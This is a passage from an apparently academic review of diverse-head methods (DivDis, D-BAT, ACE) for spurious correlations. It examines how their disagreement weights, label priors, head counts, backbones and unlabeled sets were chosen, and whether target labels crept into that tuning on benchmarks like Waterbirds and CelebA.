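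A developer can use held-out source data to detect a disagreement weight that is too high, but not one that is too low. Suppose weights of 0, 0.01, 1 and 100 give held-out source accuracies of 100%, 100%, 100% and 93%. The developer can rule out 100, because the heads fit the labels less well at that weight. The other three are tied, even though both heads may still use the background at 0.01.

In theory, any positive weight would be high enough. If the animal and the background both predict the source labels perfectly, two heads that each use a different feature can reach zero source loss with a lower disagreement penalty than two background heads. But training stops after a limited number of steps, when the harder feature usually still fits the labels less well. For example, in DivDis with a balanced unlabeled set, two background heads have a mutual information of 0.69. If moving one head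 to the animal adds 0.07 to the source loss, the move lowers the total loss only when λ1 is above about 0.1. The added loss depends on the network, the features and the length of training, so the developer does not know the minimum weight in advance.

### Weights that are too high

The upper limit is easier to find, but it also depends on the target data. D-BAT is a convenient case because its penalty applies to each image separately.

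Take a target photograph of a cow on grass, where the two concepts agree, and suppose that the network cannot distinguish it from a source photograph. The first model is certain that it shows a cow. Let $p$ be the probability that the second model gives to "cow" on such images. The source labels push $p$ up. The disagreement penalty pushes it down, and it does so on the fraction $1-r$ of target images where the concepts agree, with $r$ the mix rate. If there are as many source images as unlabeled images, the part of the loss that depends on $p$ is

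$$-\log p - \alpha(1-r)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\alpha(1-r)}.$$

At a mix rate $r$ of 0.5, $p$ is about 0.95 when α is 0.1, 0.67 when α is 1 and 0.33 when α is 4. The second model starts to mislabel source photographs once α exceeds $1/(1-r)$, which is about 1.1 at a mix rate of 0.1, 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. Source loss rises well before source accuracy falls, so it gives an earlier warning.

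The calculation assumes that target images look like source images. If the target images come from a different camera or hospital, a large network may be able to tell the two sets apart. It can then call target cows on grass "camel" and still label the source cows correctly. Source accuracy stays at 100%, so the developer cannot detect even a weight that is too high. Pagliardini and colleagues list this as a limitation of D-BAT, which fails to produce diverse features when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning a second feature. Daniels and colleagues report the same limitation for ACE, whose heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features.

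### The argument for tuning DivDis on source accuracy

Lee and colleagues nevertheless argue that source labels are enough to tune DivDis. They trained it on Waterbirds with all 16 combinations of λ1 (1, 10, 100 and 1,000) and λ2, the weight on the label-frequency term (0.1, 1, 10 and 100). For each combination they measured average accuracy on held-out source data, and both average and worst-group accuracy on target data. Measuring the source average requires only source labels, while the target average requires target labels, and worst-group accuracy requires both target labels and a record of each image's background.

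Across the grid, all three accuracies rose and fell together. A similar grid for CelebA, averaged over three random seeds, gave the same pattern. Lee and colleagues conclude that choosing λ1 and λ2 by source accuracy gives nearly the best worst-group accuracy.

This may not carry over to complete correlations. Lee and colleagues used the original Waterbirds, where about 5% of the source images break the link between bird and background. A classifier that uses only the background is wrong on those images, while one that uses the bird can be right on all of the source data, so held-out source accuracy gives some information about which feature a classifier uses. Waterbirds-CC has no such images, so source accuracy no longer gives that information, and Lee and colleagues report no such grid for it.

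The other reason is that the grid's lowest λ1 is 1, so it contains no setting close to zero, where both heads might keep relying on the background. If the worst settings in the grid are those where λ1 or λ2 is so high that the heads stop fitting the labels, all three accuracies would fall together there. That would produce a strong correlation without giving any evidence about weights that are too low.

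Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with methods that look for exceptions in the source data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, in percent. Each dataset has two rows, one with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy and the other with settings chosen by average accuracy. CVaR DRO trains on the examples with the highest loss. LfF trains two models at once and gives the second one more of the examples that conflict with the first one's bias. The figures for the three older methods come from the paper that proposed JTT.

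| Dataset and tuning | DivDis | JTT | LfF | CVaR DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | 85.6 | 86.7 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
| Waterbirds, tuned on average | 81.0 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 62.0 |
| CelebA, tuned on worst group | 55.0 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 64.4 |
| CelebA, tuned on average | 55.0 | 40.6 | 24.4 | 36.1 |

On Waterbirds, DivDis lost 4.6 points when the researchers tuned without group labels, while JTT lost 24.2 and LfF lost 33.9. This is good evidence that DivDis needs less information than the other two methods, but not that it needs no target labels, because the researchers still tuned on average accuracy over labeled target data. Lee and colleagues say this, and they rely on the grid to argue that source labels alone are enough for tuning.

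On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% under both ways of tuning, which is little better than guessing between two classes. Tuning on worst-group accuracy should find the best setting in the search, so DivDis was probably insensitive to tuning because none of its settings worked well. DivDis was 14.4 points ahead of JTT when both used average accuracy and 26.1 points behind when both used group labels.

JTT depends heavily on group labels because its first training run has to stop after the model has learned the background and before it has memorized the exceptions. Otherwise, the model's mistakes will not identify the exceptions. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, writes that researchers typically use validation data with group labels to choose the stopping point.

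Kumar proposes avoiding the choice by training the model to convergence and then applying a fixed perturbation to its training inputs. The model classifies ordinary examples by a shared rule but fits each exception individually, so the perturbation changes its predictions on exceptions far more often. Rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. The procedure needs no group labels, but it cannot replace disagreement on Waterbirds-CC, which has no exceptions.

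Lee and colleagues point out that JTT and LfF used labeled target data for tuning, so using a few target labels to choose a DivDis head doesn't draw on information that those earlier methods lacked. This is a fair defense of the comparison, but it doesn't show how many target labels DivDis needs.

### Re-testing the source-accuracy rule

Daniels and colleagues doubted the rule because, when the correlation is complete, a head can achieve the best possible source accuracy with the unintended feature. They tested source validation loss on DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, using five datasets with complete correlations and three seeds. For each method, they computed the correlation between source validation loss and test error on both the intended and the unintended concept. If the rule were useful, this correlation would be strongly positive, with lower-loss models also making fewer errors.

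The correlation was strong for D-BAT but close to zero for DivDis, so source loss gave almost no guidance for DivDis, the method for which Lee and colleagues had recommended source accuracy. For ACE the correlation was negative, so a developer who picked the model with the lowest source loss would tend to pick a bad one.

These results fit the argument about high and low weights. D-BAT pushes its models to disagree on every unlabeled image, so at most mix rates its typical error is too much disagreement. As the calculation above suggests, this also raises source loss, which a developer can see. ACE pushes for disagreement on only some images, so this error is less of a risk. Its models with the lowest source loss may be those whose heads have not yet separated. Daniels and colleagues do not test this explanation.

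They tuned the weights of all three methods by total validation loss. In an experiment on the original Waterbirds, however, choosing D-BAT models this way gave extremely poor performance, so they switched to source accuracy for that method. They presumably learned about the poor performance from labeled test data. If so, target labels influenced the choice of rule, though the change helped a competitor of ACE.

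That experiment also gives a rough idea of how much the tuning matters. Daniels and colleagues trained D-BAT on the original Waterbirds with an α of 0.15, which they had chosen without target labels. D-BAT averaged 60.2% on the test set, with a standard deviation of 19.4, while ordinary training averaged 84.7%. Pagliardini and colleagues used an α of 0.0001, which they had chosen with target labels, and reported 88.7% for D-BAT and 86.0% for ordinary training. Ordinary training scored about the same in both papers, but D-BAT's scores differed by 28.5 points.

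Besides using different weights, Pagliardini and colleagues trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) with one optimizer, while Daniels and colleagues trained both models within five epochs with another. The first model also appears to matter. When Daniels and colleagues trained D-BAT's first model on background labels instead of bird labels, the average rose to 89.6% with the same settings. An ordinary first model is already right about most birds, so a second model that disagrees with it everywhere is often wrong. A model that uses only the background is wrong on half of the target images, and disagreeing with it on those images leads the second model to rely on the bird.

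DivDis did better in the same test. Daniels and colleagues chose its weight without target labels and measured a worst-group accuracy of 67.7% (standard deviation 8.1), compared with the 81.0% Lee and colleagues had reported after tuning on target averages. Here too the training differed, so the 13-point gap does not isolate the effect of target labels.

### Published weights

The next table lists the weights for tasks with a complete correlation. The "original" column has Lee and colleagues' λ1 values, and the other columns have the values that Daniels and colleagues chose by total validation loss. ACE appears twice, once for each assumed lower bound on the mix rate. The CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC tasks differ between the two papers.

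| Dataset | DivDis λ1, original | DivDis λ1, re-tuned | D-BAT α, re-tuned | ACE λ_g, bound 0.1 | ACE λ_g, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Digit with clothing image | not used | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Waterbirds-CC | 10 | 6 | 0.15 | 8 | 3 |
| CelebA-CC | 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MultiNLI-CC | 1,000 | 64 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |

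The re-tuned DivDis weights range from 1 to 64, the D-BAT weights from 0.01 to 0.3, and ACE's weights from 1 to 8. Both groups needed a far higher λ1 for MultiNLI-CC than for the image tasks. Daniels and colleagues found this without target labels, which is evidence for the original value of 1,000.

The λ1 values of Lee and colleagues and of Daniels and colleagues may not be on the same scale. In Lee and colleagues' formula for DivDis, the penalty counts each pair of heads twice, so with two heads a λ1 of 10 multiplies the mutual information by 20. The code in their appendix instead puts the mutual information in one cell of a four-cell grid, sets the other three cells to zero and takes the mean, so the same λ1 multiplies it by only 2.5. If Daniels and colleagues applied their weights to the plain mutual information, this effective weight of 2.5 falls within the range of 1.5 to 6 that they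 found for images. Someone who copies a λ1 from a paper without checking the code could set the weight wrong by a factor of eight.

### How the original values came about

Lee and colleagues give no rule for choosing λ1 apart from the Waterbirds grid. Their list of settings has the values in the table above and a λ1 of 10 for a chest X-ray task, but no entry for Camelyon17, the dataset for one of their main results. In *DivDis*, the README of their code, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) name the file with the disagreement loss and state that all experiments share it, but they do not explain how they chose the loss's weight.

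The value of 1,000 for MultiNLI-CC is the most puzzling. The researchers most likely tried 10 first, as on the other tasks, and found it too low. They could not have learned this from source accuracy under a complete correlation. They may have used target accuracy, or they may have seen that the mutual information between the heads stayed high on the unlabeled set, which requires no labels to measure. Only the first method would have used target labels to set the weight, and readers cannot tell which was used.

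For D-BAT, the record is much clearer. Pagliardini and colleagues trained two models at each value of α and kept the value with the highest labeled validation accuracy, averaged over both models. The first model trains without the penalty and does not depend on α, so this amounts to ranking the values by the second model's accuracy. They describe three searches:

- On Waterbirds they tried six values from 1 to 0.00001 and chose 0.0001. The validation images come from the target distribution. The same images, without labels, served as the unlabeled set on which the models learned to disagree.
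- On Office-Home, a benchmark of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four visual styles, they tried seven values from 1 to 0.000001 and chose 0.00001. The validation images come from the style on which they tested.
- On Camelyon17 they tried six values from 0.1 to 0.000001 and chose 0.000001. The validation images come from a hospital that appears in neither the training data nor the test data.

The Waterbirds and Office-Home searches are oracle selection. The Camelyon17 search also uses labels from outside the source data, but it is not quite oracle selection. It resembles Zhang and colleagues' use of a separate selection domain for their clinical data. For the synthetic tasks, such as MNIST-CIFAR, the appendix gives no α and refers readers to the code.

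Daniels and colleagues write that earlier methods for learning diverse heads relied on target labels for tuning. This is true of D-BAT on Waterbirds and Office-Home, but the published record doesn't fully support it for DivDis, because Lee and colleagues argue for using source accuracy and don't explain most of their choices. Daniels and colleagues also state that the original D-BAT disagreement weights were between 0.0001 and 0.01, but they ranged from 0.000001 to 1.

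The Camelyon17 value was the lowest in the search, so the best setting might have been lower still, or even zero, which the search did not include. Based on the formula, a weight this small appears to have almost no effect. For any unlabeled image, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the second model's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is at most 1, and multiplying by α reduces that to at most one millionth. For a source image, the derivative of the loss has a size of one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The weighted penalty's derivative can match this only when the model is at least 99.9999% sure of the source label.

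D-BAT nevertheless scored 93.1% on Camelyon17, where ordinary training scored 80.3%. Part of the gain may come from something other than disagreement. For example, if the second network processes images from the test hospital during training, its normalization layers can adapt to them. A run with α at zero and the same unlabeled images would test this.

Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons for the wide range of α. Larger networks need a smaller weight because they can disagree through shortcuts more easily. A smaller weight is also better when the unlabeled data are close to the source data, because the first model is then mostly right and strong disagreement makes the second model wrong. Both reasons are plausible. A developer knows a network's size without labels, but needs target labels, or an assumption in their place, to judge whether the first model is mostly right on the target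 data.

Choosing when to stop training raises the same questions as choosing the weight. Pagliardini and colleagues trained for 60 epochs on Camelyon17, 300 on Waterbirds and 600 on Office-Home, but do not explain these numbers. Lee and colleagues train DivDis to convergence but do not define it. In the small experiment where their heads took about 100 steps to separate, the loss on the source labels fell first, while the mutual information between the heads rose. A developer who stopped as soon as source accuracy peaked could end up with two copies of the same classifier, whatever the weight.

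### Why the right weight depends on the mix rate

Daniels and colleagues use the idea of a *proper* loss to explain the problem. A loss is proper if no answer gets a lower value than the correct one. Here the correct answer is a pair of heads that matches the two true concepts on the target data.

For DivDis, let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the fractions of target inputs that the two concepts put in class 1. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the concepts are statistically independent. Independence means that the first concept gives class 1 and the second class 0 on a fraction $q_1(1-q_2)$ of the inputs, and the reverse on a fraction $(1-q_1)q_2$. The concepts then disagree at the rate

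$$r^* = q_1(1-q_2) + (1-q_1)q_2.$$

The converse also holds. The mix rate of any two binary concepts is $r = r^* - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(C_1, C_2)$, so if it equals $r^*$, their covariance is zero. Binary variables with zero covariance are independent. DivDis's disagreement loss is therefore proper if and only if the mix rate is $r^*$.

If both concepts split the target data evenly, then $r^* = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. For a less even case, take $q_1 = 0.76$ and $q_2 = 0.69$:

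$$r^* = 0.76 \times 0.31 + 0.24 \times 0.69 \approx 0.236 + 0.166 \approx 0.40.$$

These are the class frequencies in the version of CelebA-CC that Daniels and colleagues built with a mix rate of 0.10. (They report the frequencies of class 0, but the formula gives the same result for either class.) The true concepts disagree on 10% of the images, but DivDis's penalty is lowest for heads that disagree on 40%. The frequencies and the mix rate imply that the true concepts have a mutual information of about 0.30, while an independent pair has zero. A high λ1 therefore pushes the heads to disagree on many images where the true concepts agree.

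The frequencies change with the mix rate, and so does $r^*$. In CelebA-CC, $r^*$ is 0.75 when the actual mix rate is 0.75, which suits DivDis perfectly, and 0.96 when the actual mix rate is 1.

D-BAT's loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1, because it penalizes the correct pair on every image where the true concepts agree. ACE's loss is proper as long as its lower bounds hold.

A proper loss is necessary but not sufficient. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training, where the weight on disagreement is zero, is also proper, because the correct pair of heads fits the source labels perfectly. But two background heads fit them perfectly too, so ordinary training doesn't favor the correct pair. Raising the weight pushes the heads apart, but if the loss is not proper at the actual mix rate, it also pulls them away from the true concepts. The best weight is then a compromise that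 depends on how far the actual mix rate is from the one the loss assumes. When the two rates match, no compromise is needed, and a high weight does much less harm.

Some of the evidence supports this. In tests of five mix rates across six datasets, DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both got worse further from those rates. Benoit and colleagues also found that neither loss was best for every unlabeled set, both in a small example and on real image data.

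But Daniels and colleagues also report that, in early experiments, the best settings hardly changed with the mix rate. They therefore tuned each weight once, at the dataset's default mix rate, which was usually close to 0.5. This finding is hard to reconcile with their expectation that D-BAT's best weight depends on the mix rate. One possible explanation is that they judged "best" by total validation loss, and the weight with the lowest validation loss need not give the highest target accuracy. Because they tuned near 0.5, they also tested DivDis at the other mix rates with a weight chosen under its most favorable condition. Some of its decline may come from an unsuitable weight, though a proper loss would not have had this problem.

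ACE reduces the problem by partly replacing the choice of weight with a choice of lower bound. Its weights vary less between datasets, but its performance depends heavily on the bound. With a bound of 0.5, ACE did poorly at mix rates below 0.5. With a bound of 0.1, it was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1 but lost accuracy as the rate rose. A developer can at least reason about what the bound means, and may be able to estimate it from unlabeled data.

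### The label prior as target knowledge

DivDis's third term requires the expected label frequencies $p(y)$. For a task with two classes this is a single number, but it describes the target labels. Lee and colleagues suggest taking it from the source data, which assumes that the target has the same label frequencies.

To test how much the value matters, they varied it between 0 and 1 on the original Waterbirds. Even a value of 0.1 gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%, compared with 85.6% at the best settings in their other tests. They conclude that DivDis is not very sensitive to it. A rough estimate should therefore be enough, and it needs few labels. If half of the target images belong to each class, 16 randomly chosen labels give an estimate with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

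Like the grid, though, this test used source data with exceptions, where the labels already favor the bird. Under a complete correlation, the prior can also help indicate which concept is intended. In Waterbirds-CC, the more common type of bird makes up 3,498 of the 4,555 source images, or 77%. Daniels and colleagues report that the target data are split 79% to 21% by bird and 50% to 50% by background. A head that follows the bird therefore matches a prior taken from the source labels almost exactly, with a penalty of about 0.001 before multiplying by λ2. A head that follows the background has a penalty of about 0.17. At the λ2 of 10 that Lee and colleagues used, the penalties become 0.01 and 1.7.

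The source labels fit the bird and the background equally well. The prior favors the bird only because the frequency of each type of bird stays about the same from source to target while the frequency of each background changes. A developer who knows this already has information that separates the two concepts. In a different application, the label frequencies might shift while the background frequencies stay fixed, and the same term would then favor the wrong concept.

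Lee and colleagues also ran DivDis without this prior term on six complete-correlation tasks. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 77.5% to 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC and from 67.6% to 71.5% on MultiNLI-CC. It raised accuracy by 5.1 and 6.1 points on two of the four CelebA-CC tasks and lowered it by less than a point on the other two. These differences were often no larger than the variation between runs. Even without the term, DivDis kept most of its advantage over ordinary training, which got only 7.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds-CC.

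ACE similarly requires knowledge of how disagreements divide between its groups. By default, it splits its lower bound equally between them. Daniels and colleagues report that in CelebA-CC, 49% of the target images fall in one disagreement group and only 1% in the other. Even a low bound of 0.1, split equally, becomes 5% for each group, which is more than the smaller group contains, so the loss is no longer proper.

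They dealt with this by using a variant that ranks the images of all groups together and so needs no assumption about the split. They used the variant for the three realistic datasets and the even split for the three synthetic ones. In a separate comparison, the even split did much better on the balanced datasets and the variant did much better on the imbalanced ones. A developer can see from the source labels whether the classes are balanced, which is a reasonable hint about whether the disagreements are. But the balance of the disagreements depends on the target data, and Daniels and colleagues knew it because they had built the datasets.

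## Choosing the number of heads, the backbone and the unlabeled data

A developer also has to decide how many heads to train, which network to train them on, and which unlabeled inputs to use. Knowledge of the target makes each decision easier, even though none of them puts a target label into the training loss. Benchmark researchers usually have that knowledge because someone designed the data.

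### The number of heads

Lee and colleagues trained two heads on all their main benchmarks, and Daniels and colleagues trained two in every experiment. Two heads suit most of these benchmarks, which have one misleading feature alongside the intended one. When all the competing features predict the source labels perfectly, those labels cannot be used to determine how many such features there are. For example, each head would have the same source accuracy whether the animal, the background and the season all predicted every label or only the animal and the background did.

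In an appendix, Lee and colleagues tested what happens with more features. Each image in their collage task joins four small pictures in a grid: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing, and an object photograph from CIFAR. Each picture predicts the label perfectly in the source data, but the four vary independently in the unlabeled collages. The researchers then tested the heads four times, each time with labels that follow a different picture.

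The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50. Each number is the accuracy of the head that did best on that picture, so the four numbers in a row can come from different heads. Lee and colleagues also report an upper bound for each picture and results for Evading, a method that makes separate models respond to different parts of the input.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR |
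|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Evading, 8 models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Evading, 16 models | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

Lee and colleagues call it "crucial" to use the correct number of heads, and their results with two heads show the problem with using too few. One head follows the digit on 98.1% of the test images. Since the pictures vary independently, that head can match the house number on at most 51.9% of the images, which is the 50% expected by chance plus the 1.9% on which it departs from the digit. The scores of 66.5% and 62.5% must therefore both come from the other head, which mixes the house number with the clothing. Choosing between these two heads could not give a developer a good house number classifier, however many target labels were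 available.

Four heads raised the house number score by 8.6 points and the clothing score by 3.6, but the CIFAR score reached 53.4%, against an upper bound of 68.7%. Larger images gave much the same result, with 52.7% for CIFAR. So the correct number of heads was not enough to recover all four features. Lee and colleagues also knew that number only because the task has four parts by design.

### Training more heads than necessary

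A developer who does not know the number of features could train many heads and choose among them later. Lee and colleagues did this in a small example with points in a square, where 20 linear heads together covered the range of straight boundaries that fit the source labels. Little can vary in that example except the angle of the line. A neural network can vary in far more ways, and Benoit and colleagues proved that this makes disagreement between heads a weak guide.

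Suppose that the target set has four photographs, two of cows followed by two of camels. The correct answers are cow, cow, camel, camel. Here are seven other sets of answers:

- cow, cow, cow, cow
- camel, camel, camel, camel
- cow, camel, cow, camel
- camel, cow, camel, cow
- cow, camel, camel, cow
- camel, cow, cow, camel
- camel, camel, cow, cow

Any two of these agree on at most two photographs, and none gets more than two right. A flexible enough network could fit every source label and still give any of these answers on the target. Seven heads could therefore be as diverse as the methods require while the best does no better than guessing. Benoit and colleagues show that the same construction gives $2N-1$ such heads for $N$ target inputs. So we can't conclude from a low disagreement loss that the heads have found real features, or from a new head that differs from the others that the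 data contain another feature.

The proof concerns what is possible, so Benoit and colleagues also measured the effect of adding heads in practice. They trained up to five heads and reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy on Office-Home. For each method and dataset, they used the second-best starting network from a comparison described below, to see whether extra heads could make up for not using the best one. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for DivDis and of the newest model for D-BAT, which adds one model at a time.

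| Method and dataset | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, Waterbirds-CC | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| DivDis, Office-Home | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |
| D-BAT, Waterbirds-CC | 57.1 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| D-BAT, Office-Home | 61.9 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.7 |

Adding more D-BAT models cannot lower the best model's score, because the earlier models stay frozen, and on Waterbirds-CC it didn't raise the score either. By contrast, the same four combinations scored between 67.7% and 79.2% with the best starting network and only two heads.

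On Waterbirds-CC, the accuracy of DivDis's best head fell as the number of heads grew towards 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that the disagreement loss trains poorly beyond about eight heads because it averages over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so each pair has very little influence on the average. They suggest using the maximum over pairs instead, but did not test this. They did not try D-BAT with this many heads because it trains a separate network for each one, which would take too much computation.

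These results are consistent with the collage experiment, where two heads cannot separate four features. Waterbirds-CC has only two competing features by design, so a third head has no useful feature left to learn. Whether another head is worth training depends on how many features compete, and neither source accuracy nor the disagreement loss shows how many there are.

### The backbone

Many different sets of heads satisfy the training objective, so the set that training finds depends on the network's own tendencies. Benoit and colleagues tested how much this matters by training DivDis and D-BAT from ten starting networks, each either a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) or a ViT-B/16 (a transformer). Two had random weights. The others had been pretrained on ImageNet, either with its labels or with one of several self-supervised methods, which learn from images alone.

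For each starting network, they tuned the diversity weight, and for D-BAT also the length of training. They averaged results over three runs. For DivDis, they assumed an oracle that picks the better head, and for D-BAT, they report the second model. Waterbirds-CC figures are worst-group accuracy in percent. On Office-Home, they trained on product photographs and clip art, tested on ordinary photographs, and report average accuracy over 65 classes.

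| Starting network | DivDis, Waterbirds-CC | D-BAT, Waterbirds-CC | DivDis, Office-Home | D-BAT, Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 70.5 | 67.7 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels, adversarially robust | 47.1 | 49.7 | 51.4 | 55.5 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 (self-supervised) | 49.4 | 36.1 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 (self-supervised) | 22.5 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 46.1 |
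| ResNet-50, SwAV (self-supervised) | 20.4 | 22.6 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| ResNet-50, random weights | 25.0 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 22.7 | 57.2 | 70.7 | 79.2 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE (self-supervised) | 38.9 | 55.5 | 47.9 | 61.9 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO (self-supervised) | 11.2 | 47.6 | 10.3 | 61.6 |
| ViT-B/16, random weights | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

Benoit and colleagues summarize this as a drop of up to 20 points from the best to the second-best choice. The largest drop is for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, from 70.5% to 49.4%. Both networks are ResNet-50s that differ only in pretraining. The 49.4% figure has a standard deviation of 10.3 across runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though it is large. In the other three columns, the best and second-best networks are 10.5 to 17.3 points apart.

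### Finding the best backbone without target labels

The comparison uses accuracy on labeled test data to show which network was best. Benoit and colleagues write that they selected models by "validation accuracy" but don't say which data they measured it on. They took their data splits from the original papers or from the WILDS benchmark, and the Waterbirds validation set is balanced like the test set. If they selected models on that set, each figure in the Waterbirds columns already reflects some tuning on target labels.

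A developer without target labels would need another way to choose. Source accuracy helps little on Waterbirds-CC, because a network that uses only the background can reach 100%. It may help more on Office-Home, where no perfect shortcut was deliberately added. The networks with random weights score at most 10.4% on the target there, even with ordinary training, and would probably do badly on held-out source images too.

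ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a backbone, although it is easy to look up. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the candidates but reached only 38.9% with DivDis on Waterbirds-CC. The DINO network ranked third on ImageNet and failed with DivDis on both datasets.

Reusing the best network from another dataset can be even worse. The ViT trained on ImageNet labels was the best network on Office-Home for both methods, but with DivDis on Waterbirds-CC it scored 22.7%, 47.8 points below the best.

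The *agreement score* is a more promising candidate because it needs no target labels. To compute it, one trains two networks on a classifier's answers, starting from different random weights, and measures how often they agree on unseen inputs. High agreement means that networks of this type learn the classifier's rule consistently, so the rule probably reflects a real pattern in the images. Benoit and colleagues computed the score for heads trained on Waterbirds, where the correct labeling scored 0.84 and a labeling with random answers on the target scored 0.55.

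| Head | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis, random initial weights | 0.91 | 28.9 |
| DivDis, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 81.3 |
| D-BAT, random initial weights | 0.89 | 25.3 |
| D-BAT, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 59.1 |

All four heads scored at least as high as the correct labeling, so they had learned consistent rules. But the heads with random initial weights had higher agreement scores and much lower accuracy than the heads with pretrained weights. Choosing between pretrained and random weights by this score would have led to the wrong choice for both methods. The score can rule out heads with random predictions, but it doesn't distinguish a bird classifier from a background classifier.

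Both original papers can reasonably be defended on the grounds that they did not search for a backbone. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels, a standard starting point in the field. On Waterbirds-CC, a developer who followed them would have had the best of the ten networks for either method without using a target label. On Office-Home, the same default would have come second for DivDis, 14.8 points behind the best, and fourth for D-BAT, 21 points behind. So a default can be a legitimate label-free choice, but its success on Waterbirds-CC is little evidence of how it will do on a new task.

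The default may also work on Waterbirds-CC because ImageNet's categories include dozens of kinds of birds, so a network pretrained on those labels already has features for telling birds apart. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ViT learned from the same labels and did badly with DivDis. Still, a ResNet-50 that started from random weights reached only 25.0%, so 45.5 of the 70.5 points depended on pretraining. The ImageNet labels shouldn't be counted as target labels, but a developer whose intended concept is absent from ImageNet shouldn't expect the same benefit.

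Benoit and colleagues suggest training each head on a different architecture with different pretraining. The developer would then have to choose a head rather than a backbone, and users already expect to use a few target labels for that choice. Choosing among more heads would require more labels, and no one has yet shown that heads trained this way do as well as two heads on the best network.

### Why the backbone depends on the unlabeled data

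The best backbone for a given set of source data can change with the unlabeled set. Benoit and colleagues constructed an example to show this for D-BAT. They split the ten object classes in the CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of five and used this split as the correct labeling. They also took a second labeling that a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a simple fully connected network) learns more readily than the correct one, and a third that a ResNet-18 learns more readily than the correct one. The training data were about 12,000 images on which all three labelings agree.

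They made two unlabeled sets of about 24,000 images each. In one, the labeling the MLP tends to learn was wrong on every image, and the one the ResNet tends to learn was wrong on half. In the other, the roles were swapped. The training data were the same throughout.

| Unlabeled set | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's preferred labeling always wrong | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| ResNet's preferred labeling always wrong | 55.4 | 77.0 |

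The figures are test accuracy in percent, and guessing scores 50. D-BAT's first model learns the labeling its architecture is biased toward, and the second model then disagrees with it on every unlabeled image. The second model is therefore right on all of these images if the first is always wrong, but on only half of them if the first is wrong on half. A ViT and a ResNet-18 showed the same reversal with smaller gaps.

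This case is artificial, and Benoit and colleagues compare its construction to an adversarial attack. They tested it only for D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to behave similarly. But the reasoning applies to any use of D-BAT. To know which architecture suits an unlabeled target set, the developer needs to know the error rate of each architecture's first model on that set.

### How researchers composed the unlabeled sets

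Someone may have used labels to assemble an unlabeled set. Lee and colleagues used each benchmark's target validation images as unlabeled data. Waterbirds' creators had balanced these images so that bird and background are independent, as DivDis's loss assumes. A developer who collected photographs of wild birds would find few landbirds on water.

Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR fell by up to 30 points when the mix rate of the unlabeled data moved away from the rate that worked best for each method. The decline remained when they tuned the diversity weight separately for every mixture, using labeled data with a balanced mixture. The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC. D-BAT averaged 84.6% there at a mix rate of 1 and 82.8% at 0.5, and a version of DivDis that trains one model at a time averaged 84.8% and 86.1%. Both fell to about 74% when the unlabeled set contained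 no conflicts.

Lee and colleagues used annotations more directly in their chest X-ray experiment. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a thin tube, so many X-rays of patients with the disease also show a drain. A classifier may learn to detect the drain instead, which doesn't help diagnose patients who haven't been treated yet. Lee and colleagues sampled their unlabeled set from the validation data so that half the images showed a drain.

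That sampling requires someone to know whether each candidate image shows a drain. This is a label for the misleading feature rather than for the disease, but it is still an annotation of target data, and it identifies the shortcut that the method is supposed to discover. The sampling also doesn't determine the mix rate, because the ratio only sets how often drains appear. The mix rate depends on how often drain or disease occurs without the other, which someone could only set by knowing the disease labels too.

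On this task, DivDis modestly raised AUC for diseased patients without a drain, from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Pseudo-labeling, a standard method that trains on a model's own confident answers, reached 0.721. Lee and colleagues report no run with an unbalanced unlabeled set, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the sampling.

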